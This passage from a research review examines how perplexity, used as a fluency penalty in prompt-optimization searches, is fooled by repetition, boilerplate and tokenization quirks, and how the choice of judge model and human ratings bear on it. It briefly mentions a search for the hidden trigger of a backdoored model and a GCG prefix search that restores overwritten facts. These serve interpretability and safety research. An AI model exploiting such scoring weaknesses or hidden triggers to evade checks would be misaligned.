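Perplexity depends on an average over tokens, and copies add tokens to the average at almost no cost. Let h be the cross-entropy of a block of text when it first appears and c the cross-entropy of each later copy. With k copies in all, counting the original, the whole text has a cross-entropy of

$$H_k = \frac{h + (k-1)\,c}{k} = c + \frac{h-c}{k}$$

The following figures are hypothetical. They assume that the model's loss averages 8 nats per token on a block of gibberish and 0.3 nats per token on copies of that block, so it typically gives each copied token a probability of about 0.74.

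| Copies in all | Cross-entropy (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | about 2,981 |
| 2 | 4.15 | about 63 |
| 3 | 2.87 | about 18 |
| 4 | 2.23 | about 9 |
| 8 | 1.26 | about 3.5 |

Repeating the block makes the text longer but no more readable. Yet two copies are enough to lower the perplexity to the level of ordinary phrases, and four lower it below the 16 to 19 that GPT-2 large assigns to whole Wikipedia articles. With more copies, the perplexity approaches 1.35 (e^0.3).

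The copying doesn't have to be this accurate. Two copies of the block stay under the 6-nat limit that Thompson and colleagues set for ordinary text as long as the second averages less than 4 nats per token, which means a typical token probability above 1.8 per cent. The weaker self-reinforcement of random tokens therefore doesn't reliably keep repeated blocks of them above the limit.

### Repetition in measured scores

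In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of repetition using the same Wikipedia passages and scoring model, GPT-2 large, that they used to study length. They repeated the last few tokens of each passage a set number of times. A good measure of quality should have scored nearly all the altered passages worse than the originals.

| Change to the passage | Mean perplexity | Passages with higher perplexity than before |
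|---|---|---|
| None | 411.99 | |
| Last token repeated once | 235.39 | 70.2% |
| Last token repeated three times | 87.78 | 24.6% |
| Last token repeated nine times | 36.48 | 0.5% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 35.74 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated three times | 14.43 | 0% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated twelve times | 4.84 | 0% |

The right-hand column is more informative than the means. A few passages with enormous perplexities, many of them probably very short, dominate the original mean, as its standard deviation of 3,546 shows. The mean could therefore fall when the last token was repeated once, even though GPT-2 large gave most passages a higher perplexity. This increase disappeared when the repetition continued or when the repeated span was longer.

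Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding tokens also lengthens a passage, which by itself tends to lower perplexity. But length cannot explain much of the effect in the longer passages, since ten extra tokens are a small change to a passage of 87 tokens, the average here.

More recent judges have the same weakness. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) studied ways of pushing a model's output towards or away from a concept, such as carrots, including prompting, further training and changes to the model's internal activations. A separate model, OLMo2-13B, computed the perplexity of the results. Five of the continuations show how the scores relate to the writing.

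| Continuation | Perplexity under OLMo2-13B |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated with small variations | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about roots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A factual sentence about London's finance industry and population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

A useless repetition and a correct but very simple description had the two lowest perplexities. Perplexity cannot distinguish them because the words in both are easy to predict. The carrot question is good English, but its perplexity is nearly twelve times that of the repetition because it has few words to provide context and one of them is unexpected.

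Macocco and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each combination of model, method and concept, and had a larger language model rate their fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. Repetitive text had low perplexity and low fluency, while some fluent text had high perplexity because its style was elaborate. The share of different words in a text, which can be measured without a language model, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. That result depends partly on how these methods fail, since pushing the model strongly towards a concept often made it repeat the concept's name.

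Altering a model's activations too strongly often causes such repetition. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, every method led to repetitive output at the highest strengths tested. Some of the output repeated the target word, and some repeated phrases unrelated to the target.

### Stock wording and predictable patterns

A text can also be predictable without repeating itself. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied passages that Pythia models had memorized. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Low-perplexity passages were much more likely to be memorized than high-perplexity ones.

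Most of the memorized passages were recitations, which Prashanth and colleagues define as text with at least six duplicates in the training collection. These were mainly website boilerplate, religious texts, software licences and other legal wording in natural language, and standard pieces of web pages in code. Among passages with many duplicates, memorized and unmemorized ones had nearly the same perplexity, so perplexity no longer distinguished them. A model can apparently predict stock wording easily even when it cannot reproduce it word for word.

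Other passages were reconstructions, which the model could continue by following a pattern and so might reproduce exactly without having seen them. Prashanth and colleagues looked for two patterns, short repeating sequences such as "Go Go Go" and numbers that increase between fixed separators, as in a chapter index. Larger models memorized more text of every kind, but reconstructions barely increased as a share of the total. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, continued these patterns almost as well as the one with 12 billion. A small judge model is therefore likely to give low perplexity to a numbered list too.

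The line between memory and pattern-following is in some doubt. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages by the attention patterns they produce in Pythia. If the categories of Prashanth and colleagues reflected different mechanisms, the networks should have learned to tell them apart. They did so poorly, scoring 64.7 per cent on the worst-recognized category. A simpler scheme, which separated guessed, recalled and unmemorized passages, scored at least 89.0 per cent in every category and remained well ahead after an adjustment for having fewer categories.

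A guessed passage is one whose first half largely determines its second. Such passages include approximate repetitions as well as strict patterns, and their attention maps can show the diagonal lines that come from matching earlier text. Template text is therefore predictable partly because the model can copy it. For example, a numbered list repeats its separators and layout, so the model only has to predict the next number.

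Stock wording lowers a prompt's perplexity even when it covers only part of the prompt. Suppose that four tokens of a 12-token prompt activate the feature and have a loss of 8 nats each, while the other eight belong to a familiar notice and have a loss of 0.5 nats each. The average loss is 3.0 nats, a perplexity of about 20, which is lower than that of the average slice of the Pile, even though the four tokens that activate the feature could be gibberish. Wang and colleagues saw a small version of this effect in punctuation: removing the last punctuation mark from each passage raised the mean perplexity from 169 to 280. A full stop is often easy to predict, so including it lowers the passage's average loss.

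The opening words of a notice are harder to predict than the rest, because the model needs a few words to recognize the wording. Prashanth and colleagues gave their models 32 tokens of context, more than many optimized prompts contain in total. Template wording is therefore likely to lower perplexity less in a short prompt than in a complete licence, unless the first words are already distinctive.

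Some features do respond to licences or numbered lists, and for them a prompt made of template text is the right result. But the same text would also get a low perplexity if it had entered the prompt only because it lowers the fluency penalty, so perplexity alone can't distinguish the two cases.

### Why the most probable text is not typical

Even a perfect model of human writing would make a poor target for a search that minimizes perplexity. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is the more likely result at every toss. But the probability of that sequence is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Typical sequences contain about 60 heads. Each is less probable than all heads, but there are so many of them that together they account for nearly all the probability. The all-heads sequence has a cross-entropy of 0.51 nats per toss,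 compared with an average of 0.67 for real sequences.

An ordinary paragraph contains some surprising words, because people write to convey something new. Greedy decoding removes these surprises by always choosing the most probable next token. Macocco and colleagues credit two papers from 2020 with showing that pursuing high likelihood leads to predictable, repetitive text. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human sentences and let them continue greedily for up to 300 tokens. The models fell into a repeating loop in 82 per cent of cases.

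Xu and colleagues attribute the loops to self-reinforcement. Greedy decoding produces sentences with a high initial probability, and repetition raises the probability of such sentences the most. After a sentence has occurred twice, a third copy is even more probable than the second was. Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time and does not guarantee the most probable text overall, but it shows that a preference for high probability tends to lead to repetition.

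Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, put the general problem in mathematical form. They were concerned with diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions in parallel. Computing the probability that such a model gives to a text is usually impractical, so researchers instead take samples of its output and measure their perplexity under a fixed judge, often GPT-2 large. Call the generator G and the judge R. The average cost of the generator's texts is

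$$H_\times(G,R) = \sum_x G(x)\,[-\log R(x)] \;\ge\; -\log R(x^\star)$$

where x ranges over all texts of a given length and x* is the text to which R gives the highest probability. The left side is a weighted average of the costs of individual texts, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. The two sides are equal only if the generator always produces x*, or another text with exactly the same probability.

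Now suppose that the generator imitates the judge perfectly, so that G and R are the same. Its average cost is the entropy of R, which is higher than the cost of x* unless R gives every text the same probability. A program that prints one text forever would therefore score better than a perfect copy of the judge. Franca and Tong also split the cost into two parts:

$$H_\times(G,R) = H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)$$

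H(G) is the generator's entropy, a measure of how varied its texts are. The other term is a divergence that grows when the generator produces texts to which the judge assigns low probability. A lower score can mean that the texts are more like the judge's own, or only that they are less varied.

A prompt search is an extreme case because it looks for individual strings and isn't rewarded for variety. In the EPO objective, only the activation term keeps the search away from the judge's most probable string, and that term counts for less as λ increases. A different judge would have a different most probable string, but the inequality would still hold.

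### Four samplers that produce nonsense

Finding the single most probable text is impractical because there are too many candidates, but Franca and Tong showed that crude approximations are enough to get good scores. They built four text generators, or samplers, from counts of tokens and phrases in a text collection. None required training or access to the judge.

- **Top-k IID** draws every token independently from the k most common tokens, according to their frequency.
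- **Mirror** draws the first half of a text in the same way and then copies it to make the second half.
- **Periodic** lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again from the top whenever it reaches the end.
- **Phrase bank** joins randomly chosen five-token phrases from among the most common ones in the collection.

They compared the output with real text and with text from trained diffusion models. The texts were 1,024 tokens long for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 128 tokens for LM1B, a collection of news sentences. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 large throughout.

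| Source of the text | Perplexity, OpenWebText | Perplexity, LM1B |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 56.9 |
| Trained diffusion model with the lowest score | 19.3 | 72.1 |
| Periodic | 19.6 (400 tokens) | 29.4 (64 tokens) |
| Mirror | 40.8 (5,000 tokens) | 62.0 (5,000 tokens) |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 (5,000 phrases) | 79.4 (1,000 phrases) |
| Top-k IID | 99.9 (64 tokens) | 75.0 (32 tokens) |

The Periodic text for OpenWebText begins with punctuation and short words such as "the", "to" and "of", and is the same every time. Its perplexity is almost as low as that of real text. On LM1B, a cycle of 64 tokens has about half the perplexity of real news sentences. Top-k IID, which has no word order, has lower perplexity on OpenWebText than two of the trained models, which scored about 110.

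These results closely fit the arithmetic of repetition. Mirror has the structure of the two-copy example, and its score of 62.0 on LM1B is almost the same as the 63 in the table above. The 400-token cycle runs about two and a half times in a text of 1,024 tokens. If the copied tokens have a loss of 0.3 nats each, an average perplexity of 19.6 implies that the first pass through the list has a loss of about 7 nats per token, a perplexity of more than 1,000. On this estimate, GPT-2 large gives the list a perplexity typical of gibberish on the first pass, and the later passes bring the average down.

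Franca and Tong also tried cycle lengths other than 400 tokens. A range of shorter cycles, which repeat more often in the same space, had perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far below the 17.1 of real text.

Researchers who use this kind of score often also check for repetition by computing the entropy of a text's token counts, which is low if a few tokens dominate. Periodic passes easily, with an entropy of 5.93 on OpenWebText compared with 5.48 for real text, because it uses 400 different tokens about equally often. The check doesn't take token order into account, so it cannot detect a long sequence that repeats. Measures that compare whole collections of texts rejected all four samplers, as did most of the language models that Franca and Tong prompted to compare samples directly.

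Trained models can also produce repetitive or similar texts with low perplexity when nobody has designed an attack. With more refinement steps, two of the diffusion models reached lower perplexities than real text, but their output became less like real text by another measure. One model began to repeat tokens within each text, and the other model's texts became more alike.

### What carries over to short prompts

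The samplers' texts are far longer than optimized prompts, which had 12 or 20 tokens in the EPO experiments. A 12-token extract from the 400-token cycle contains no repetition, so its perplexity would probably be in the hundreds or thousands. The samplers' scores are therefore weak direct evidence about short prompts. However, the inequality holds for texts of any length, and copying also lowers a short prompt's perplexity when the repeated block is short enough.

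Short blocks gain somewhat less than the simple formula suggests. An induction head needs a matching token before it can raise the probability of the one that followed, so the first token of a copy still comes as a surprise. Take a 12-token prompt made of six gibberish tokens and one copy of them, with the same illustrative costs as before. The six original tokens and the first copied token cost 8 nats each, and the remaining five cost 0.3 each:

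$$H = \frac{7 \times 8 + 5 \times 0.3}{12} \approx 4.79$$

The perplexity is about 120 instead of 63, but 120 is still only one standard deviation above the average for 12-token slices of the Pile. Twelve different gibberish tokens with the same per-token loss would have a perplexity of 2,981.

At λ = 1, the 3.2-nat reduction raises the EPO objective as much as 3.2 more units of activation would. That is more than three quarters of the activation gap between the most fluent and the strongest prompt for the layer 2 neuron in Pythia-12B. A search could therefore favor a repetitive prompt even if repetition lowered activation considerably. If six tokens are enough to activate the feature, repetition may not lower activation at all, and the repeated gibberish would score as well as readable prompts.

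The search may have trouble building such a prompt, however. If it replaces one token at a time, copying the first token of a block helps little until the next token is copied too. Repeating a single token is simpler, but the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that one extra copy usually raises perplexity and that the benefit begins at around three. The search can reach repetition most easily when repetition also raises the activation, as it does for features that detect repetition, because each added copy can then improve the objective before the fluency score improves.

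## What does a separate language model change as judge?

A separate judge can remove faults specific to one model, such as the high probability that the instruction-tuned Gemma model gave to odd first tokens. It can't remove faults that all language models share, such as scoring repeated text as fluent. It also creates practical problems, because language models often split the same text into different tokens and the researcher has to choose among many possible judges.

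### Adding a second model to the search

The simplest case is a reference model that uses the same list of tokens as the model under study. The EPO objective then becomes

$$L_\lambda(t) = f_S(t) - \lambda H_R(t)$$

where S is the model under study and R is the reference model. Both models can take the same one-hot vectors as input, so the program runs a backward pass through each and adds the results:

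$$\frac{\partial L_\lambda}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial f_S}{\partial x_i} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial H_R}{\partial x_i}$$

Here xᵢ is the one-hot vector at position i. Each gradient has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, so the two can be added entry by entry even if the models differ in size. Suppose a token would raise the activation by an estimated 0.8 and the reference model's cross-entropy by 0.3. The combined estimate is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 at λ = 2, a slight improvement, but it falls to −0.1 at λ = 3, and the token will probably miss the shortlist.

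A reference model with a different vocabulary cannot contribute to the gradient. The program has to decode each finished candidate to text and re-encode it with the reference model's tokenizer before scoring it. The reference model therefore affects which candidates the program keeps but not which tokens it shortlists.

A reference model that only scores candidates has a much weaker influence on fluency than a perplexity term in the gradient step. With the EPO settings, 512 shortlisted tokens at each of 12 positions allow 6,144 replacements, and the program tries 32 of them per prompt in each round. If one replacement in a hundred kept the text fluent, then in about 72 per cent of rounds a prompt would have no fluent variant for even a perfect judge to select. Keeping self-perplexity in the gradient step would help, but the first model's token probabilities would then determine which candidates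 the reference model scores.

### Token sequences that do not survive as text

Decoding a prompt to text and tokenizing it again may not give the same tokens. Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes or characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merge rules. A given text therefore always produces the same tokens, called its canonical encoding. But many other token sequences decode to the same text, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out, and even "Hello, world" has hundreds of them.

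A prompt search replaces tokens without applying the tokenizer's merge rules, so it can easily produce a token sequence that the tokenizer would not produce from the same text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2's tokenizer.

| Tokens before decoding | Tokens after re-encoding |
|---|---|
| th + e | the |
| tha + n + ks | thanks |
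| Th + ing | T + hing |
| Th + inging | T + hing + ing |

The last example becomes longer, so a 12-token prompt may become 13 tokens long. The share of token sequences that are canonical falls exponentially with length, so the problem is hard to avoid by chance.

A judge with the same vocabulary receives these sequences unchanged, with "th" and "e" as separate tokens. That combination never occurs in its training data, so the judge will usually give the "e" a low probability. A judge with a different vocabulary is given the decoded text, which contains the ordinary word "the", so its score misses a fault that self-perplexity would have penalized.

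The activation may also change, because the search measured it on the tokens "th" and "e", but anyone who copies the prompt into a text box will give the model the single token "the". *Broken Tokens?* reports that language models still perform tasks well with unusual tokenizations, although *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that this depends on the language. Even when a model performs a task well, a particular neuron may respond differently, so researchers should measure the activation again after re-encoding.

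A simple test is to decode the prompt, encode it again and check that the tokens are unchanged. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, built this test into a GCG search. They studied models whose stored facts had been overwritten, for instance so that a quarterback became a midfielder, and looked for a prefix that would bring back the original answers. They wanted a prefix that works through an ordinary text interface, so the search considered only token sequences that pass the test. The resulting prefix restored 49.0 per cent of facts not used in the search. A prefix made of freely chosen embedding vectors restored about 80 per cent, but such vectors don't have to correspond to tokens, so the gap is weak evidence of how much the test lowered the percentage restored.

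With BPE and two other common types of tokenizer, a search that builds prompts from left to right can discard a prompt as soon as it becomes non-canonical. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves that, for these tokenizers, adding more tokens can't make a non-canonical sequence canonical.

Some token sequences don't decode to valid text. Many tokenizers work on bytes, and a Chinese character or an emoji takes several, so a token may contain only part of a character. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) describes a tokenizer that reproduced all 206,448 sentences in a test covering 204 languages. Its guarantee holds for sequences that came from encoding real text, not for the arbitrary sequences a search produces. The reference model's tokenizer can also introduce changes. *TokEval* (2026) lists three causes: standardizing different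 forms of the same character, replacing unknown symbols and altering spaces.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) uses a tokenizer whose tokens are whole words, so that its optimized prompts contain no word fragments and are easier to interpret. This approach can't be used to study an existing model, which works only with the tokens it learned.

### Comparing scores across tokenizers

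Different tokenizers also make per-token scores incomparable. Take a prompt of 60 characters that two models split differently.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12 | 15 |
| Total cost (nats) | 48 | 51 |
| Cost per token | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Perplexity | about 55 | about 30 |
| Cost per character | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Model B has the lower perplexity even though it assigns the whole prompt a lower probability. Its total is three nats higher, so the probability is about one twentieth of model A's. Its average is lower only because the total is divided by 15 tokens instead of 12. Dividing by the number of characters gives both models the same denominator and ranks them correctly.

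Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, dealt with a similar problem in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Their texts were already divided into words, but the word boundaries often didn't match the boundaries of the model's tokens. They found the shortest stretches of text that began and ended at a boundary in both divisions, then added up the surprisal of the tokens in each stretch. If one tokenizer split "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable" and another split it into "unbel" and "ievable", the shortest shared stretch would be the whole word. The same method could show where two judges score a prompt differently, for example at a name that was missing from one judge's training data.

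Zhu and colleagues also report an average negative log-probability per character of 5.3 nats for a detective novel and 4.3 for news reports, under a model based on three-word sequences from Chinese Wikipedia. These values are far above the 0.80 in the example because a Chinese character carries much more information than a letter, so per-character values are comparable only within one writing system.

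Per-character scores have their own bias when the prompts differ, because a long word's surprisal is divided among more letters. A 16-letter word with a surprisal of 6 nats adds 0.375 per character, while a 4-letter word with a surprisal of 3 nats adds 0.75. A search that minimized this score would tend to select long words. It would also need a larger λ. At five characters per token, λ has to be five times as large to have the same effect as with a per-token score.

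Many tokenizers attach the space between words to the word that follows, so the probability of "car" after "I sold the" includes the probability of every sentence that continues with "carpet". *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) corrects for this by counting the space after a word as part of that word. In a prompt search, the same correction would penalize prompts that stop in the middle of a word, such as the EPO prompt ending in "un".

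Even in a fair comparison of two models on one prompt, the perplexities depend on both how unusual the prompt is and how good the models are. A weak model assigns high perplexity to all text, so each judge needs its own baseline from ordinary passages, like the one from the Pile.

### Which model should be the reference?

A larger model from the same family is the easiest choice, since it usually shares the vocabulary and its gradients can be used in the search. Thompson and colleagues recommend larger judges, writing that these need more computation but gave prompts that people found easier to understand. They report no measurement of this, and their published experiments cannot illustrate it, because they used Pythia-12B, the largest model in its family, to judge its own prompts.

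Another choice is between a base model and a chat model. Developers train a base model to continue many kinds of text, then turn it into a chat model by training it further to answer users in a fixed format. A base model seems the better judge for prompts that resemble web pages, code or books. A chat model may suit prompts that imitate user messages, provided they appear in the usual format. However, chat training mostly rewards good replies, so it may not improve the model's predictions of what users write. If the model under study is a chat model, its base model is a convenient reference and usually has the same tokens. These suggestions are based on how developers train the models, not on a comparison of prompt search results.

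Using an old standard model such as GPT-2 large as judge makes results comparable with earlier papers. But nonsense can easily get a good fluency score from it, as the four nonsense samplers showed, and its training data stop at the end of 2017. That cutoff could matter in safety research. Graham and colleagues searched for the trigger of a model that misbehaves when it receives news headlines from 2023, and some of the prompts they found mentioned the COVID variant Omicron. GPT-2 would probably give such text a high cross-entropy because it is new, so a search with GPT-2 as judge might reject the words that reveal the trigger. Graham and colleagues list dependence on a particular judge among the limitations of cross-entropy.

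An n-gram model is a different kind of judge, which estimates a word's probability from how often it follows the preceding word or words in a text collection. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, computed these probabilities from six collections, the largest with trillions of tokens. When a sequence never occurs in the collection, their method uses a shorter one.

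An n-gram model is useful in prompt searches mainly because it cannot copy from earlier in the prompt. Suppose a prompt consists of six gibberish tokens, at 8 nats each, followed by one copy of them. A neural model that recognizes the copy may give the prompt a perplexity of about 120, as calculated earlier. An n-gram model that looks back only two tokens assigns the copy almost as many nats as the original, so the perplexity stays near 3,000. The search also needs no gradient from the n-gram model, because replacing a token changes at most three terms in the sum, its own and those of the next two tokens, and a program can look up the exact effect.

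However, the same short context prevents an n-gram model from detecting that the end of a sentence doesn't fit its beginning. Common phrases strung together at random would still score well, and so would licence notices and other stock wording.

### Model size and human reading times

Research on reading gives a reason to doubt that larger judges are always better. People tend to spend longer on words they don't expect. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is its negative log-probability under a language model. They test whether surprisal improves predictions of reading times beyond what word length and frequency explain. A fluency penalty averages the same quantity, so if a judge's surprisals are high where readers slow down, its perplexity is more likely to reflect how hard a text is for people.

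*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models on two sets of reading times. Larger models had lower perplexity but predicted reading times less well. They especially underestimated how long people spend reading names, perhaps because they had memorized more sequences from their training data. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) found that the fit of most models peaks after about two billion training tokens, whereas the Pythia models were trained on 300 billion.

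The larger models may have fit reading times worse because they had been trained on the test passages. To check this, Oh and colleagues trained three models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage. The larger models still fit all five sets of reading times worse. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports a similar pattern for brain scans.

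Another explanation, from Michaelov and Levy, is that reading times may depend mostly on simple statistics about neighbouring words. In ordinary reading, the eyes usually rest on a word for less than a quarter of a second, which is too short for the brain to work out the full meaning of everything before it. In their data, reading times correlated best with the frequency of single words and two-word sequences, and less well with the frequency of longer sequences. Language models also matched reading times best at the stage of training when their predictions most resembled those of an n-gram model. These results give some support for using n-gram models as judges, at least where the aim is ease of reading.

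Two studies from autumn 2026 complicate the earlier findings. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) finds that GPT-2 medium consistently predicts reading times better than GPT-2 small on OneStop, a large English dataset released in 2025, whereas earlier work had usually found the small model to be the best. Zhu and colleagues trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on three kinds of text. The table shows how much each model's surprisals, taken late in training, improved predictions of total reading time. Higher figures are better, but only figures in the same row are comparable.

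| Text | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model was the best predictor for the novel and by far the worst for the encyclopedia-style passages. The n-gram explanation accounts for only part of this difference. As training continued, the largest model moved away from n-gram statistics by the same amount on the novel and on the news reports, but it lost only 3 per cent of its peak fit on the novel, compared with 24 per cent on the news reports. Zhu and colleagues cannot say whether genre is responsible, because they had only one work of fiction.

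These results don't directly contradict Thompson and colleagues. Reading times show how long people spend on each word of well-written text, while Thompson and colleagues asked whether people understand strange prompts. A larger model could be better at distinguishing sense from nonsense and still assign too low a perplexity to rare names. One EPO prompt reads "The reason why Dadaab was created, and the", with a perplexity of about 41 under Pythia-12B, close to the average for a slice of the Pile. Dadaab is a refugee complex in Kenya, and a reader who has never heard of it may find the prompt harder than its perplexity suggests. Michaelov and Levy also mention evidence that models trained on more data are better at predicting other signs of language processing. Size is therefore a poor guide to a judge's quality unless researchers test the judge on prompts like their own.

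### Private and shared errors

What a second judge can correct depends on where the errors come from. Suppose that an ideal judge would give a prompt t the cost q(t), and that model A gives it

$$H_A(t) = q(t) + c(t) + e_A(t)$$

where c is an error that similar language models share and e_A is an error private to A. A search that minimizes H_A prefers prompts for which both errors are negative.

An invented prompt has q = 7, c = −2 and e_A = −1.5. Model A gives it 3.5 nats per token, slightly less than the average 12-token slice of the Pile under Pythia-12B. Model B has no private error on this prompt and gives it 5.0. If B has the same baseline, that is just over one standard deviation above the mean, so the prompt looks less ordinary than it did under A. But the ideal score of 7 is three standard deviations above the mean, and B's score misses most of that difference because it includes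 the shared error c.

Private errors include Gemma's preference for certain word fragments at the start of a text. When the model under study is the judge, they also include any effect the feature itself has on the fluency score, such as the effect of neurons that control the model's confidence. Similarly, Macocco and colleagues chose an outside judge because they were altering the models' internal activations and could not know how this would affect the models' own probabilities.

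Replacing one neural language model with another doesn't remove the errors they share. Both give low perplexity to repeated text, which they can predict by copying, and to common licences, which were in the training data of both. Both can also give good writing a high perplexity. One of the models that Macocco and colleagues studied described a sound as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Macocco and colleagues cite this fluent description as the kind of original text that gets a high perplexity.

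Separate judges also vary in how independent they are. Two Pythia models have the same vocabulary and training data, so they probably share more errors than a Pythia model and a Llama model do. A judge from the same family is therefore less independent, though technically convenient. An n-gram model differs more because it lacks the copying error, but it has learned the same stock phrases if its counts come from similar text.

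Using a reference model, B, inside the search leads it to favour prompts that exploit errors specific to B instead of errors specific to A. Later work has averaged the penalty over several models, which reduces the effect of errors specific to each model but not of errors they share.

Replacing the judge also has a drawback. The first model's own probabilities are a rough guide to the text on which its features formed, and a reference model trained on different data may be a worse guide. If the feature responds to a programming language that the reference model has hardly seen, the penalty will push the search away from ordinary code in that language, even though the researcher needs to find such code.

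## Do human readers agree with perplexity?

Comparing two language models' perplexities can't reveal errors the models share. Human ratings provide an outside check, but people answer only the question researchers ask them. Graham and colleagues asked how fluent a sentence was. Cardoso and colleagues asked how clearly a prompt showed the pattern that a feature responds to. Franca and Tong asked which of two excerpts read better.

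| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues | Franca and Tong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Material | 80 story sentences | 180 prompts for 60 SAE latents | 300 pairs of 35-word excerpts |
| Question | How fluent is it, from 0 to 5? | How recognizable is the pattern, from 1 to 5? | Which is more fluent, natural and coherent? |
| Main result | Rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy | No significant gain from a fluency penalty | Rank correlation of 0.67 with the best model rater |

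### Fluency ratings of rewritten stories

The highest agreement comes from the story task in *ContextBench*, where a method rewrites one sentence so that the model predicts a different word at the end of the story. Graham and colleagues took 20 sentences from each of four methods: EPO, EPO-Assist, EPO-Inpainting, and GPT-4o given a written request. Five annotators rated each sentence from 0 (completely unnatural or incoherent) to 5 (perfectly natural). Ranking the sentences by average rating gave almost the same order as ranking them by cross-entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Graham and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is a good proxy for fluency in their setting.

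However, the four methods produce text of very different quality, and that alone can create a high correlation. In the full story experiment, 95 per cent of GPT-4o's sentences had a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the range Graham and colleagues consider roughly typical of human text. The share was 76 per cent for EPO-Assist and 40 per cent for EPO.

Suppose that the methods did not overlap at all, so that every sentence from the best method beat every sentence from the next on both measures, and so on down to the worst. Suppose also that within each method the ratings had nothing to do with cross-entropy. The expected rank correlation for four groups of 20 would then be

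$$\rho = 1 - \frac{20^2 - 1}{80^2 - 1} = 1 - \frac{399}{6399} \approx 0.94$$

This is the published figure, so a judge that could tell only which method had written a sentence would do equally well. Real methods do overlap, however, and if two neighbouring methods were indistinguishable, the same calculation would give only 0.84. Cross-entropy and the annotators therefore probably agreed to some extent within methods too. Separate correlations for each method would show how much, but Graham and colleagues do not report them. Agreement within methods matters for prompt searches because they mostly compare variants of prompts from a single method.

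Ratings are also less reliable when the sentences are closer in quality. Graham and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.95 for the average of five annotators, which corresponds to about 0.79 for a single annotator. This correlation estimates the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the sentences. For example, these values would result if the sentences' true fluency had a variance of 2.0 and each annotator's error had a variance of 0.53. Among sentences from one method, where the true variance might be perhaps 0.3, the same annotators' correlation would be 0.74 for the average of five and 0.36 for one.

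The sentences also differed from the prompts that researchers use to study features. For the story task, the search started from a fluent sentence and changed it to shift the model's prediction. One result, "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", is good English. For SAE latents, the search started from random strings and optimized for a higher activation, so it can more easily drift into word fragments or repetition. A sample with few repetitive sentences can't test how cross-entropy handles repetition. Repetition was common in the experiments of Macocco and colleagues, where perplexity did not correlate with a language model's fluency ratings.

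Graham and colleagues do not name the model that computed the cross-entropy for the rated sentences. Their general description refers to the output distribution of the model the search is working on, so the result probably concerns self-perplexity. They did not compare it with perplexity under a reference model, which might have matched the annotators better or worse.

The other puzzle is how Graham and colleagues obtained the 20 EPO-Inpainting sentences, a quarter of those in the human study. The method uses each token's activation to choose which tokens to keep, and the story task has no such scores. They give this as their reason for leaving the method out of the story results, but they do not explain where the 20 sentences came from. Perhaps they used a version that chose the tokens to keep in some other way.

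### Corrections for length and word frequency

Linguists have studied a similar question by asking speakers of a language how natural ordinary sentences sound, a quality called acceptability, and comparing the ratings with the sentences' probabilities. *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2017) used English sentences that had been machine-translated into other languages and back to introduce varied faults. Raw probability was a poor guide to the ratings because it falls with sentence length and word rarity, which people mostly disregard.

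Cross-entropy corrects for length by averaging over tokens. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) also corrects for word frequency. For a sentence s of n tokens,

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log p(s) - \log p_u(s)}{n}$$

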